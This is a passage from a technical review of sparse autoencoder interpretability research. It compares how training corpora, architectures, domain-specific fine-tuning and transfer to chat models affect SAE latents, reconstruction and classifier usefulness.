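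Undertraining probably doesn't explain all of Cho's result. If it did, SAEs trained on the same corpus with different seeds should have differed as much as those trained on different corpora, but they shared 55% of their latents. The Pile doesn't seem unusually slow to learn from either, because the follow-up found a 54% overlap between seeds on it. There is no such baseline for RedPajama. For the larger models in the follow-up, the overlap between seeds is so low that the SAEs would need more training before corpora could be compared.

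Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they kept from the same stream of text, comparing random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. Farthest-point sampling favours unusual activations, and on Gemma at 5 million tokens the activations it chose were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream. Random selection gave better reconstruction and did better on most tests that involve removing or altering latents. In 79% of matched comparisons, a language model could describe the latents from farthest-point sampling more accurately.

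Differences in sparsity may explain part of this trade-off. The BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma had a target of 80 active latents per token. At 50 million tokens, they used about 80 on the test text with random selection but 58 with farthest-point sampling. Fewer active latents tend to make reconstruction worse and latents easier to describe. Still, the experiment shows that selecting activations differently can change an SAE's measured quality even when the documents and token budget stay the same.

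### Reconstruction and usefulness

Changing most of an SAE's latents doesn't necessarily make it better or worse. Two SAEs trained from different seeds can share only half their latents and still reconstruct activations equally well. The claim that the corpus "dominates" therefore has to be tested separately for reconstruction and for usefulness on a task.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of architectures, covering more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens of the Pile in the same order. With fewer than 100 latents active per token, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK and JumpReLU, and ReLU recovered the least. Between 100 and 500 active latents, most of these differences nearly disappeared, though ReLU still recovered less than the others.

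Ghosh and colleagues tested four of the designs on FineWeb with the same evaluation code. These are their results for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents and 500 million tokens:

| Architecture | L0 | Loss recovered | Freedom from absorption (1 is best) | Accuracy of a classifier using one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 107 | 97.9% | 0.48 | 78% |
| JumpReLU | 83 | 99.0% | 0.73 | 72% |
| BatchTopK | 81 | 99.0% | 0.75 | 73% |
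| Matryoshka | 80 | 98.7% | 0.98 | 78% |

The ReLU SAE used more latents than the BatchTopK SAE but left about twice as much of the loss unrecovered (2.1% against 1.0%). In the Qwen study, a mismatched corpus also roughly doubled the unrecovered loss on Pile text, but raised it by only about 30% on chat text. So replacing an old architecture can improve reconstruction as much as choosing the right corpus. Among newer architectures, the corpus probably matters more than the choice of architecture, provided the test text differs from the training text.

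Architectures differ much more on absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one does. Matryoshka SAEs almost eliminated it, while the ReLU SAE scored below 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues had already found a similar advantage on the Pile, so it holds on at least two web corpora. In their tests, Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of eight measures, despite slightly worse reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK. They report that such hierarchical designs lead by 30% to 40% on absorption and on spurious correlation removal. To measure spurious correlation removal, they train a classifier on biased examples, in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, and test whether removing a few gender latents makes it classify by profession instead.

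The result for spurious correlations is less secure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on this test fell during training for two of four SAEs at a standard setting, as if training had made them worse. On artificial data, SAEs that were truly better also tended to score lower when the test removed many latents. In Karvonen and colleagues' own tests, the advantage appeared on Gemma but not on Pythia 160M. They think the smaller model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

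The effects of smaller architectural changes are hard to distinguish from chance. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and split the variation in each score into parts due to the variant, the seed and the point in training. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On nine other measures, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

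Which of these choices most affects an SAE's usefulness depends on the task. The refusal experiments compared SAEs of the same design, and the corpus largely determined whether a single latent came close to the refusal direction. A Matryoshka SAE trained on the Pile might do better at this than a ReLU SAE trained on the same corpus, but none of these studies tested it. If a researcher needs a latent that is active on *every* word beginning with S, the architecture probably matters more than the choice between two web corpora.

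Results on general classification give only a weak case for choosing either a model's own generated text or web text as the training corpus. Cho and colleagues found that SAEs trained on generated text did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, covering six models and three tasks. If neither corpus were better and the comparisons were independent, a result at least that favourable to generated text would occur about 12% of the time.

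### An experiment that would settle the ranking

A factorial experiment, which trains SAEs with every combination of settings, could show whether the effect of the corpus depends on the architecture. Cho's design can't show this because it changes one setting at a time from a single baseline. For example, three corpora (web text, chat and code), three architectures (TopK, ReLU and Matryoshka), two widths and two levels of L0 make 36 combinations. Five seeds for each would require 180 SAEs per model and layer, fewer than Karvonen and colleagues trained in total.

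For a fair baseline, each seed should also have its own sample of each corpus, or 15 samples in total. The language model would need to process each sample only once, because the same activations could train all 12 designs. Saving every SAE at 50 million, 500 million and 2 billion tokens would show whether the differences between corpora shrink with more training.

For the latents themselves, the analysis would compare average overlaps under one-to-one matching. Let S₀ be the overlap between SAEs that differ only in seed and sample, S_c the overlap when the corpus differs as well, and S_a the overlap when the architecture differs instead. The effects to compare are

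$$S_0 - S_c \quad \text{and} \quad S_0 - S_a$$

If S₀ were 60%, S_c 35% and S_a 50%, the corpus would account for 25 percentage points and the architecture for 10. Repeating the calculation for each architecture would show whether some architectures are less sensitive to the corpus. Where widths differ, the overlap should be measured as a share of the smaller SAE's latents. Five SAEs give ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole SAEs, not pairs.

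Reconstruction and task scores are measured on one SAE rather than a pair, so Chanin's method of splitting the variation would suit them. Every SAE should be tested on all three kinds of text, since testing only on chat would favour those trained on chat. The experiment needs two levels of L0 because the best level may differ between corpora. It should also cover at least two models and several layers. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs at each layer of GPT-2 and found that a larger share of latents reappeared across seeds in later layers, so a result from one layer may not hold at another.

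Even with this design, the ranking would depend on the choice of corpora and architectures. Mixing the corpora in different proportions would make the comparison more informative. If replacing 5% of the web text with chat changed as many latents as replacing TopK with Matryoshka, the corpus would be the more important choice for most practical purposes. Ordinary differences between web corpora would matter less than the architecture if 80% of the text had to be replaced to have the same effect.

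## Training on a chosen domain: gains, costs and limits

Researchers who study one subject, such as medicine or chatbot behaviour, can choose an SAE's corpus to suit it. They have four main ways to do this:

- **Oversample the topic.** Train on the usual general mix, with extra text about the topic added.
- **Fine-tune a general SAE.** Take an SAE already trained on general text and continue its training on domain text.
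- **Train a second SAE on the errors.** Leave the general SAE as it is, and train a small one to supply what the first leaves out on domain text.
- **Train only on the domain.** Start from random weights and use no general text at all.

If the allocation argument is right, all four should produce more latents for the domain's concepts, because each makes those concepts a larger part of what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. The four differ in how much domain text they need and in how they affect the general latents.

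### Adding text on one topic

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the interpretability team's trial of oversampling on Claude 3 Sonnet. The team wanted latents specific to biological weapons, but found few even in its SAE with 34 million latents. The most relevant ones covered dangerous or illegal items in general. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the latents that best predicted harmful prompts were about particular aspects of the topic. The note is preliminary and does not report how many such latents appeared or which general ones the SAE lost in exchange.

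In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether latents of this kind are useful. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless biology prompts, using either the SAE's latents or the model's raw activations as input. Oversampling improved the latent-based classifier on every test set except the one written by people. The other test sets were synthetic, like the text added to the SAE's corpus, so part of the gain may come from the style of synthetic text.

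The best result for latents came from a test set translated into other languages and encodings. A classifier using an SAE trained on a mix with 90% biology text scored 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a test on Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better on the human-written prompts. Bricken and colleagues consider raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most. They also found that if the model was trained with markers for the user's and assistant's turns, the SAE's corpus and the classifier's prompts need them too.

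### Finding domain text and weighting rare cases

Text on a narrow topic can be hard to collect. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with a small sample and searched a general corpus for more text like it. In their physics experiment, they used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find 13.9 million related tokens in OpenWebText. They then fine-tuned an existing 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text.

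They compared several ways to search. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the sample, giving rarer words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a separate neural network to turn each passage into a vector that reflects its meaning, and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the sample's. A further step reorders the results by

$$\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z')$$

where L is the SAE's loss, z a candidate passage and z′ the sample. If this product is positive, a small training step on the candidate also lowers the loss on the sample.

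For the baseline, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the same SAE on OpenWebText as a whole, so the two SAEs differed only in the text used for the extra training. At the same L0, the model predicted physics text better with the SAE trained on retrieved text. Dense retrieval beat keyword search, and reordering the results helped slightly. An SAE can learn the style of a domain corpus as well as its subject. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on other physics papers but worsened them on physics questions and instructions.

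Choosing the text doesn't change the fact that training minimises an average, which favours the common concepts within the domain. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

Here L_i is the ordinary loss on example i in a batch of N, and t sets the strength of the tilt. The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as t approaches 0, and the largest loss in the batch as t grows. Suppose nine tokens each have a loss of 1 and a tenth, which involves a rare concept, has a loss of 3. The average is 1.2, while the tilted loss is 1.49 at t = 1 and 2.54 at t = 5. The tenth token's share of the influence on training rises from 10% under the ordinary average to 45% at t = 1 and more than 99.9% at t = 5. Because the tilt gives more weight to any example with a high loss, whether or not it involves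 a rare concept, an odd activation that represents nothing useful would get the same weight as a rare concept with the same loss.

On physics text, tilted SAEs had latents for more of the rare words, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could describe them more accurately. The latents also tended to be broader, which Muhamed and colleagues think makes them better for detecting a concept than for controlling it precisely. Better reconstruction of a domain doesn't guarantee more interpretable latents. SAEs fine-tuned on the same text with the *ordinary* loss were no easier to interpret than the baseline, even though the model predicted physics text better with them.

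A more practical test used the task described earlier in which a classifier learns from biased examples, with only male professors and female nurses. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs for Pythia 70M on 8 million tokens that they had retrieved using just five biographies. They then removed the latents most responsible for the reliance on gender and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring group, such as female professors:

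| SAEs used | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Retraining the classifier shrinks the 12.5-point advantage to half a point with full-sized SAEs, but the advantage remains large with the smaller ones. This is consistent with the choice of text mattering most when latents are scarce. However, the smaller general SAE was not trained further after losing seven eighths of its latents, while the fine-tuned one was. Further training on general text might also have repaired some of the damage.

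### Fine-tuning compared with a second autoencoder

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured what fine-tuning costs and proposed a second SAE as the alternative. Let x̂ be the general SAE's reconstruction of an activation x. The second SAE learns to predict the error that remains:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W'_{dec}\,\sigma(W'_{enc}\,x + b'_{enc})$$

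The function σ keeps only a few latents active. Training on domain text minimises

$$\|e - \hat{e}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}$$

where the last term is a sparsity penalty, and only the second SAE's weights change. In use, the two outputs are added to give x̂ + ê. The second SAE receives the whole activation as input, but its target is only the error. It has no decoder bias, so when none of its latents is active it adds nothing and the general SAE's output stays as it was.

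For the main experiments, Koriagin and colleagues trained a general SAE for Qwen2.5 7B on educational web pages, then adapted it to UN debates, chemistry and Russian text, with a billion tokens of each. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, of which about five could be active per token. These are the shares of variance explained for UN debates, with L0 in brackets:

| Method | General text | UN debates |
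|---|---|---|
| General SAE, unchanged | 0.719 (50) | 0.693 (56) |
| Second SAE on the errors | 0.719 (50) | 0.774 (61) |
| 1,024 new latents added, and only those trained | 0.716 (52) | 0.774 (64) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.515 (81) | 0.850 (50) |

Full fine-tuning gave by far the best reconstruction of the debates, but on general text, explained variance fell from 0.719 to 0.515 and the SAE used 31 more latents per token. General-text explained variance also fell with the other domains, to 0.448 after fine-tuning on chemistry and 0.517 after Russian. The second SAE avoided this loss but produced a smaller gain.

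The second SAE has only a slight advantage over adding new latents. On UN debates the two methods explained the same share of variance, and on chemistry and Russian the added latents explained 1 to 2 percentage points more. The second SAE used fewer latents per token in all three domains and did less harm to performance on general text. Both methods fall far short of full fine-tuning on domain text, partly because they can change only 1,024 latents.

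A second SAE helps more when the general one performs poorly on the domain. For Russian, adding one raised explained variance from 0.455 to 0.725 and cut the model's prediction loss with the SAEs in place from 4.72 to 2.06. The method also worked with an SAE from Llama Scope, a public suite for Llama 3.1 8B, but explained variance on Russian rose much less, from 0.657 to 0.713. Several second SAEs can run together, and with all three active, the Qwen SAE explained 0.770 of the variance on UN debates and 0.715 on general text.

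Training the second SAE too briefly can undo these benefits. Second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%, because their latents were still poorly defined and activated where they shouldn't. With more than 200 million tokens, the drop was below 1%. Someone who checked only the score on the chosen domain would miss this problem.

Fine-tuning doesn't always erase general latents, either. The chat fine-tuning of Gemma Scope SAEs described earlier mostly improved results on the Pile. Fine-tuning on very little text may hardly change an SAE. When a general SAE for Gemma 2B was fine-tuned on collections of 1 to 10 million tokens of school and college textbooks, its encoder vectors barely moved, so its latents kept their old labels. The fine-tuned SAE still recovered slightly more of the model's performance on the textbooks than the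 general SAE and a second SAE used together. However, the second SAE's latents activated less often on web text and were less like the existing ones. In a blind comparison, raters also judged them more specific to the subject than latents from an SAE trained on the textbooks alone. The better method depends on whether a researcher wants accurate reconstruction or new latents to study.

New latents are not necessarily correct ones. Suppose the model represents a chemistry concept by the direction (0, 1), and the general SAE has a science latent with encoder and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). On an activation that contains only the chemistry concept, at strength 1, the science latent has an activity of 0.8 and reconstructs (0.48, 0.64). The error is

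$$(0,\,1) - (0.48,\,0.64) = (-0.48,\,0.36) = 0.6\,(-0.8,\,0.6)$$

A second SAE trained on this error learns the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the model's direction for the concept. This second SAE corrects the error exactly, but a researcher who used its decoder vector as the chemistry feature would have the wrong direction.

Koriagin and colleagues also found that the second SAE's latents had lower cosine similarity to the general latents than those from the other methods, and took this as a sign that they were new. But the low similarity is partly a result of the method itself. In the same example, the new latent is at right angles to the science latent because the science latent has already removed everything along its own direction.

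The labels give better evidence of novelty. For a latent active on oxygen in chemical contexts, the three closest general latents concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Labels were also better, on average, at predicting where the second SAE's latents would be active than where general latents would be (0.75 against 0.67). However, the second SAE's latents were tested on chemistry text and the general latents on web pages, so the gap may partly reflect how easy chemistry text is to sort.

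### Training only on medical text

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that researchers should stop seeking a general SAE and train a separate one for each domain. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At the same L0, these explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than the matching Gemma Scope SAEs and recovered more of the loss. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on at least 4 billion tokens, about 80 times as many.

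O'Neill and colleagues also examined the SAEs' errors. If an SAE lacks a latent for a direction that the model uses, the missing part stays in the error x − x̂, and a linear function of x can predict some of it. The medical SAEs' errors were harder to predict this way, which suggests that these SAEs missed fewer such directions in medical text. Their latents were also more medical, and included ones for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the ear. The Gemma Scope latents shown for comparison included ones for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

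The gain in explained variance could mean that the medical SAEs came closer to Gemma's own features for medicine, or only that they were tested on text like their training text, which raises an SAE's score. In the Qwen comparison, training on the corpus used for testing, instead of the other corpus, raised explained variance by about 6 percentage points. O'Neill and colleagues describe no held-out medical text and no test on general text, and they scored the latents' labels on the training corpus.

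The text is also narrow. About 94% of the examples come from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, and the team put everything into one format. This leaves fewer concepts to represent, so the same number of latents can cover a larger share of them.

In the extreme case where a corpus produces only 1,000 different activations, an SAE with 1,000 latents could memorise them by giving each its own latent. It would reconstruct them all perfectly with an L0 of 1, without identifying anything they have in common. The widest medical SAE has about a million latents, or one for every 47 training tokens, so a held-out test would help rule out partial memorisation. Memorisation is less plausible for the narrowest medical SAE, which had about 3,000 training tokens per latent.

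The general SAE explained 71.9% of the variance on its own kind of text and 69.3% on UN debates, a drop of less than 3 percentage points. The fully fine-tuned SAE explained 85.0% on the debates, about 13 points more than the general SAE explained on its own kind of text. Most of that gain probably comes from using every latent on a narrower range of text. Medicine may differ, but a narrow corpus would be expected to produce a large gain in explained variance whether or not the latents match the model's features.

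This is still useful to someone who only studies medical text, because the SAE leaves less of the activation unexplained. But lower reconstruction error is weak evidence about the features the SAE has learned. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the classification study discussed below, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well SAEs do on the tasks researchers care about.

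A latent for "often" isn't a failure, since the model presumably has to represent that word in medical text too. The medical SAEs have similar latents, including one for conjunctions and prepositions that mark exceptions and another that is active on "lapse" within "prolapse". In the lists O'Neill and colleagues publish, every label for either kind of SAE predicts its latent's activity with an F1 score above 0.9. The listed labels therefore differ more in subject than in how well they predict activity, although the medical SAE's labels scored better over a larger sample.

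A fairer comparison would train a second set of SAEs with the same design and the same number of tokens (49 million), but on general text, and then test both sets on medical writing from another source, such as clinical notes. It would also need a direction whose role in the model is already known, as the refusal study had.

### Chat data and linear classifiers

The 2025 experiments on detecting harmful intent by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer to that standard, because they measured usefulness rather than reconstruction. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap between the best single latent and a linear classifier on raw activations. The team also looked for the cause of the remaining gap.

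Smith and colleagues first allowed the classifier to use more latents. About 20 were enough to fit the training prompts and to work on new prompts of the same kind, but accuracy fell on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The linear classifier on raw activations scored above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar kinds. They had expected the latent classifier to do better on these, since a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

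Another test measured how much relevant information the SAEs discard. The team trained linear classifiers on the SAEs' reconstructions and compared them with a classifier trained on the real activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the reconstruction classifiers scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the SAEs fine-tuned on chat text, so better-matched text removed only about a fifth of the loss.

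The SAEs may not be the only reason for the failure. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be one of the model's basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. A classifier trained on labelled examples can still combine whatever directions predict the labels, but an SAE learns without labels. The SAEs had also helped improve the classifier. From one latent that was active on question marks, the team discovered that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected this before the final tests.

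Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods without SAEs gave similar results, even on tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as finding spurious correlations in data. The translated biology prompts are an exception, but they are one test set. After its own results, the DeepMind team concluded that chat data helps an SAE for a chat model, but not enough to make SAEs the best tool for this task, and it gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

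For anyone who wants an SAE for a chat model, the DeepMind team recommends starting with one trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on a modest amount of chat data. This was the easiest of the methods described earlier and no less effective than the others. Resetting some latents before fine-tuning could make the SAE harder to interpret.

### The corpora behind public suites

Most researchers use SAEs that someone else trained, so they usually don't choose the corpus. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained the base-model SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. They then fine-tuned these SAEs for the chat models, on data whose user prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers.

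Every base-model SAE in the suite has a chat counterpart, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. This makes the suite convenient for studying the effect of chat text, but the two SAEs in each pair differ in both training text and model, and the chat SAE starts from the base SAE's weights. Latents could therefore match because fine-tuning did not change them. For one combination of width and L0 at selected layers, the suite also includes SAEs trained with different seeds, which provide the baseline that the refusal study lacked.

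The main new SAE suite of 2026 is Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba Cloud introduced for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. At least some of its SAEs, including those for Qwen3 30B A3B, use a base model's activations. Before using one of these SAEs to study a chatbot, a researcher should check what text it was trained on and whether that text included conversations.

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has a TopK SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, each trained on 110 million tokens of code alone. As with the UN debates, more training on one kind of text made the SAEs worse on another. The versions saved after the first 50 million tokens reconstruct the model's written reasoning better than the final ones do, so the developer kept both.

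## Using an autoencoder on text or models it was not trained on

People often apply public SAEs to text unlike their training corpus, or to a fine-tuned version of the model they were trained on. The SAE may then reconstruct activations poorly, a latent may no longer detect the same concept, or the label someone wrote for a latent may no longer describe when the latent is active. An SAE can have some of these problems without the others, even on a single new corpus.

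Suppose an SAE has a cooking latent with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and a chemistry latent with (−0.6, 0.8). A researcher runs the SAE on pharmacy text, where the model represents medicines with the direction (0, 1). If both latents have an activity of 1, they reconstruct the activation (0, 1.6) exactly. Explained variance is perfect, but the cooking latent is active on text that has nothing to do with cooking.

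An SAE can also reconstruct an activation poorly while a latent still detects its feature. If activations on a French legal text contain a French component and an unfamiliar component that is orthogonal to it and twice as large, an SAE that reconstructs only the French component misses four fifths of the activation's squared length. Its French latent can still be active on exactly the French words.

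A latent might detect instructions such as "stir" and "add". Someone who has looked only at cookbooks may label it "recipes". The latent still detects instructions in software manuals, so only the label is wrong.

Explained variance and loss recovered can be used to answer only the first question. Both fell when researchers tested Pile SAEs on chat text and chat SAEs on Pile text.

### Detecting unanswerable questions

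In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents that detect a concept in one dataset also detect it in others. They chose a concept that takes many forms, whether a question is answerable. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31 of a chat version of Gemma 2. With 2,000 labelled examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, they looked for latents whose value at the last token predicted whether the question had an answer. They then tested the best latents on four other datasets. For comparison, they trained linear classifiers on the raw activations for SQuAD and tested them in the same way.

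| Dataset | An unanswerable example | Test examples | Results at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage lacks the answer | 1,800 | Best latents about 80%, linear classifier about 90% |
| IDK | Similar to SQuAD | 484 | A few latents match the linear classifier |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question paired with the wrong passage | 2,000 | Latents do badly |
| Equations | The sum uses a letter with no given value | 2,000 | Several latents and the linear classifier do well |
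| Celebrities | The age of someone with an invented name | 600 | A few latents do well, the linear classifier badly |

Heindrich and colleagues used SQuAD to choose the latents, and the other datasets are new relative to it. The SAEs were trained on ordinary pretraining documents, not on SQuAD. The experiment therefore tests whether a latent that detects a concept in one kind of text also detects it in another. In their later abstract for *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, they report that latents performed anywhere from almost randomly to better than the linear classifiers.

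Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference, so the problem seems to come from the content of the questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single latent on the other datasets. The linear classifiers were also unreliable, as their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly depending on which SQuAD examples they were trained on.

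When the team searched each dataset separately, they found latents with over 80% accuracy on every one, though these often differed from the ones they had found with SQuAD. They conclude that good latents exist but the usual search misses them. Luck can't explain the 80%, since the best of 131,000 random guessers would score only about 60% on 484 examples. But a latent for famous actors would also score well on the celebrity dataset without detecting answerability. The results don't show whether the SAE split up a general concept that Gemma has or Gemma has no such concept.

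### New combinations and new concepts

New text can also combine concepts from the training data in new ways. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, simulated this by training on examples that paired concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, then testing on examples that paired concept 1 with concept 3. SAEs did poorly on the new pairs. One possible cause is the encoder, which computes every latent's activity in a single pass using weights fitted to the training combinations.

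To test this, they replaced the encoder with a search, run from scratch on each activation, for a sparse combination of dictionary vectors that reconstructs it. The search handled new combinations almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but it did not close the gap with the SAE's dictionary, because many of the decoder vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. This result is expected from the earlier French-recipe example, since no encoder can properly represent an English recipe with a single French-recipe vector.

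The new text may also contain a concept that was missing from the corpus. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using activations from the vision model DINOv3 on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained SAEs with and without the photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, then looked for a latent, or a group of latents all active together, that picked out each class.

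| SAE | F1 for tench, with tench in training | F1 for tench, without it |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

A single TopK latent scored 0.98 when the training data included tench. Without tench, the best TopK score came from combining latents learned from other classes. Leaving tench out barely affected the other nine classes.

The ReLU score of 0.74 combines a precision of 0.94 with a recall of 0.61. The latents would flag 61 of 100 tench photographs, along with about four of other classes. Someone who checked only the flagged photographs would see almost all tench and could easily overlook the 39 that the latents missed. Tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate with a linear classifier, so the latents might do worse on a held-out class that resembles the others.

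Zhang and colleagues also generated artificial activations that lay outside the range of the real ones. When these made up 20% of the test points, only 2.2% of them fell inside the region that the chosen latents assigned to a class. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the points lay in random directions, where they are easy to exclude. Choosing latents that exclude them also increased the error on real photographs, which rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs as the share of artificial points grew. An SAE can therefore ignore meaningless inputs and still miss many examples of a real concept that its corpus lacked.

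### Labels and the text behind them

Most labels come from the passages on which a latent is most active, so they can only describe what the searched text contains. Researchers encountered this problem before they used SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents and other objects. Each set suggested a clear label unrelated to the other two.

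Across four corpora, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in BERT's activation space. A shared pattern among a direction's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents anything in the model.

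Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The corpora occupy different regions of the activation space, so the sentences that rank highest along a given direction come from a different region in each corpus. Sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things, so each corpus's top ten share a theme. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Some neurons kept a consistent relation to particular words across corpora. Within any one corpus, a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose in between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora.

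SAE latents may be less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons, because they are inactive on most text and a weak accidental match often falls below the threshold. But they are still susceptible to it. Zhang and colleagues studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words beginning with B. A language model's description of it scored 0.93 on a sample of held-out words, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The latent was also active on strings such as "getBean" and "listBox", where the B comes later, and the sample did not contain words in their true proportions.

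The usual advice, which goes back to the BERT study, is to check a label on several datasets. For a borrowed SAE, one of these should be the new text, since repeating the search on it requires no retraining. It also helps to read passages that activate the latent only moderately, because a label that is too narrow is more likely to fail on them.

### The same text on a fine-tuned model

An SAE can also be tested on a different model while the text stays the same. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports such tests, using SAEs trained on the base and chat versions of several models, always with text from the Pile. In Mistral 7B Instruct, the base model's SAE did almost as little damage to next-token prediction as the chat model's own SAE, though it used more latents per token. The results for Qwen1.5 0.5B were similar.

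Transfer failed in two cases. The first involved less than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, whose activations are extremely large. An SAE from the other model reconstructed these activations very badly, and the errors spread to later predictions, so the team left these tokens out of the main tests. Fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million chat-model activations largely solved this, whereas training the chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million. The second case was the first version of Gemma 2B, whose SAEs did not transfer at all. Its base and chat weights differ more than usual.

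Galichin and colleagues think that the small effect of fine-tuning on activations only partly explains why base SAEs transfer well to chat models. They ran base and chat models on the same web text and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of the total at the layers they studied. Even on these tokens, the squared error between the chat activation and the base SAE's reconstruction of it was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error between the chat and base activations.

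However, the SAE used different latents for the two models. The number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. These SAEs allow 100 active latents per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

They found the same thing for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Using one SAE trained on the base model, they chose the 64 latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests in each of the base and chat models. Only five latents were in both groups. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's 64 cut it only to about 70%. So an SAE can transfer well to a chat model even when a list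 of refusal latents chosen on the base model does not.

Comparing activations directly can hide such changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. The average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.96, but the cosine similarity between the latents' activities fell as low as 0.557. Chopra interprets this to mean that fine-tuning rewrote narrow parts of the model's representation.

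A component common to nearly all tokens could explain much of the gap. Suppose this component makes up 90% of an activation's squared length and fine-tuning doesn't change it. If the remaining parts before and after fine-tuning have a cosine of only 0.6, the whole activations still have a cosine of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The raw cosine can therefore be high even when fine-tuning has greatly changed the part that distinguishes one token from another.

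Some claims that fine-tuning creates new concepts come from crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models at once. These claims are not always reliable. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sparsity penalty can make a concept present in both models look new.

### Why models transfer better than corpora

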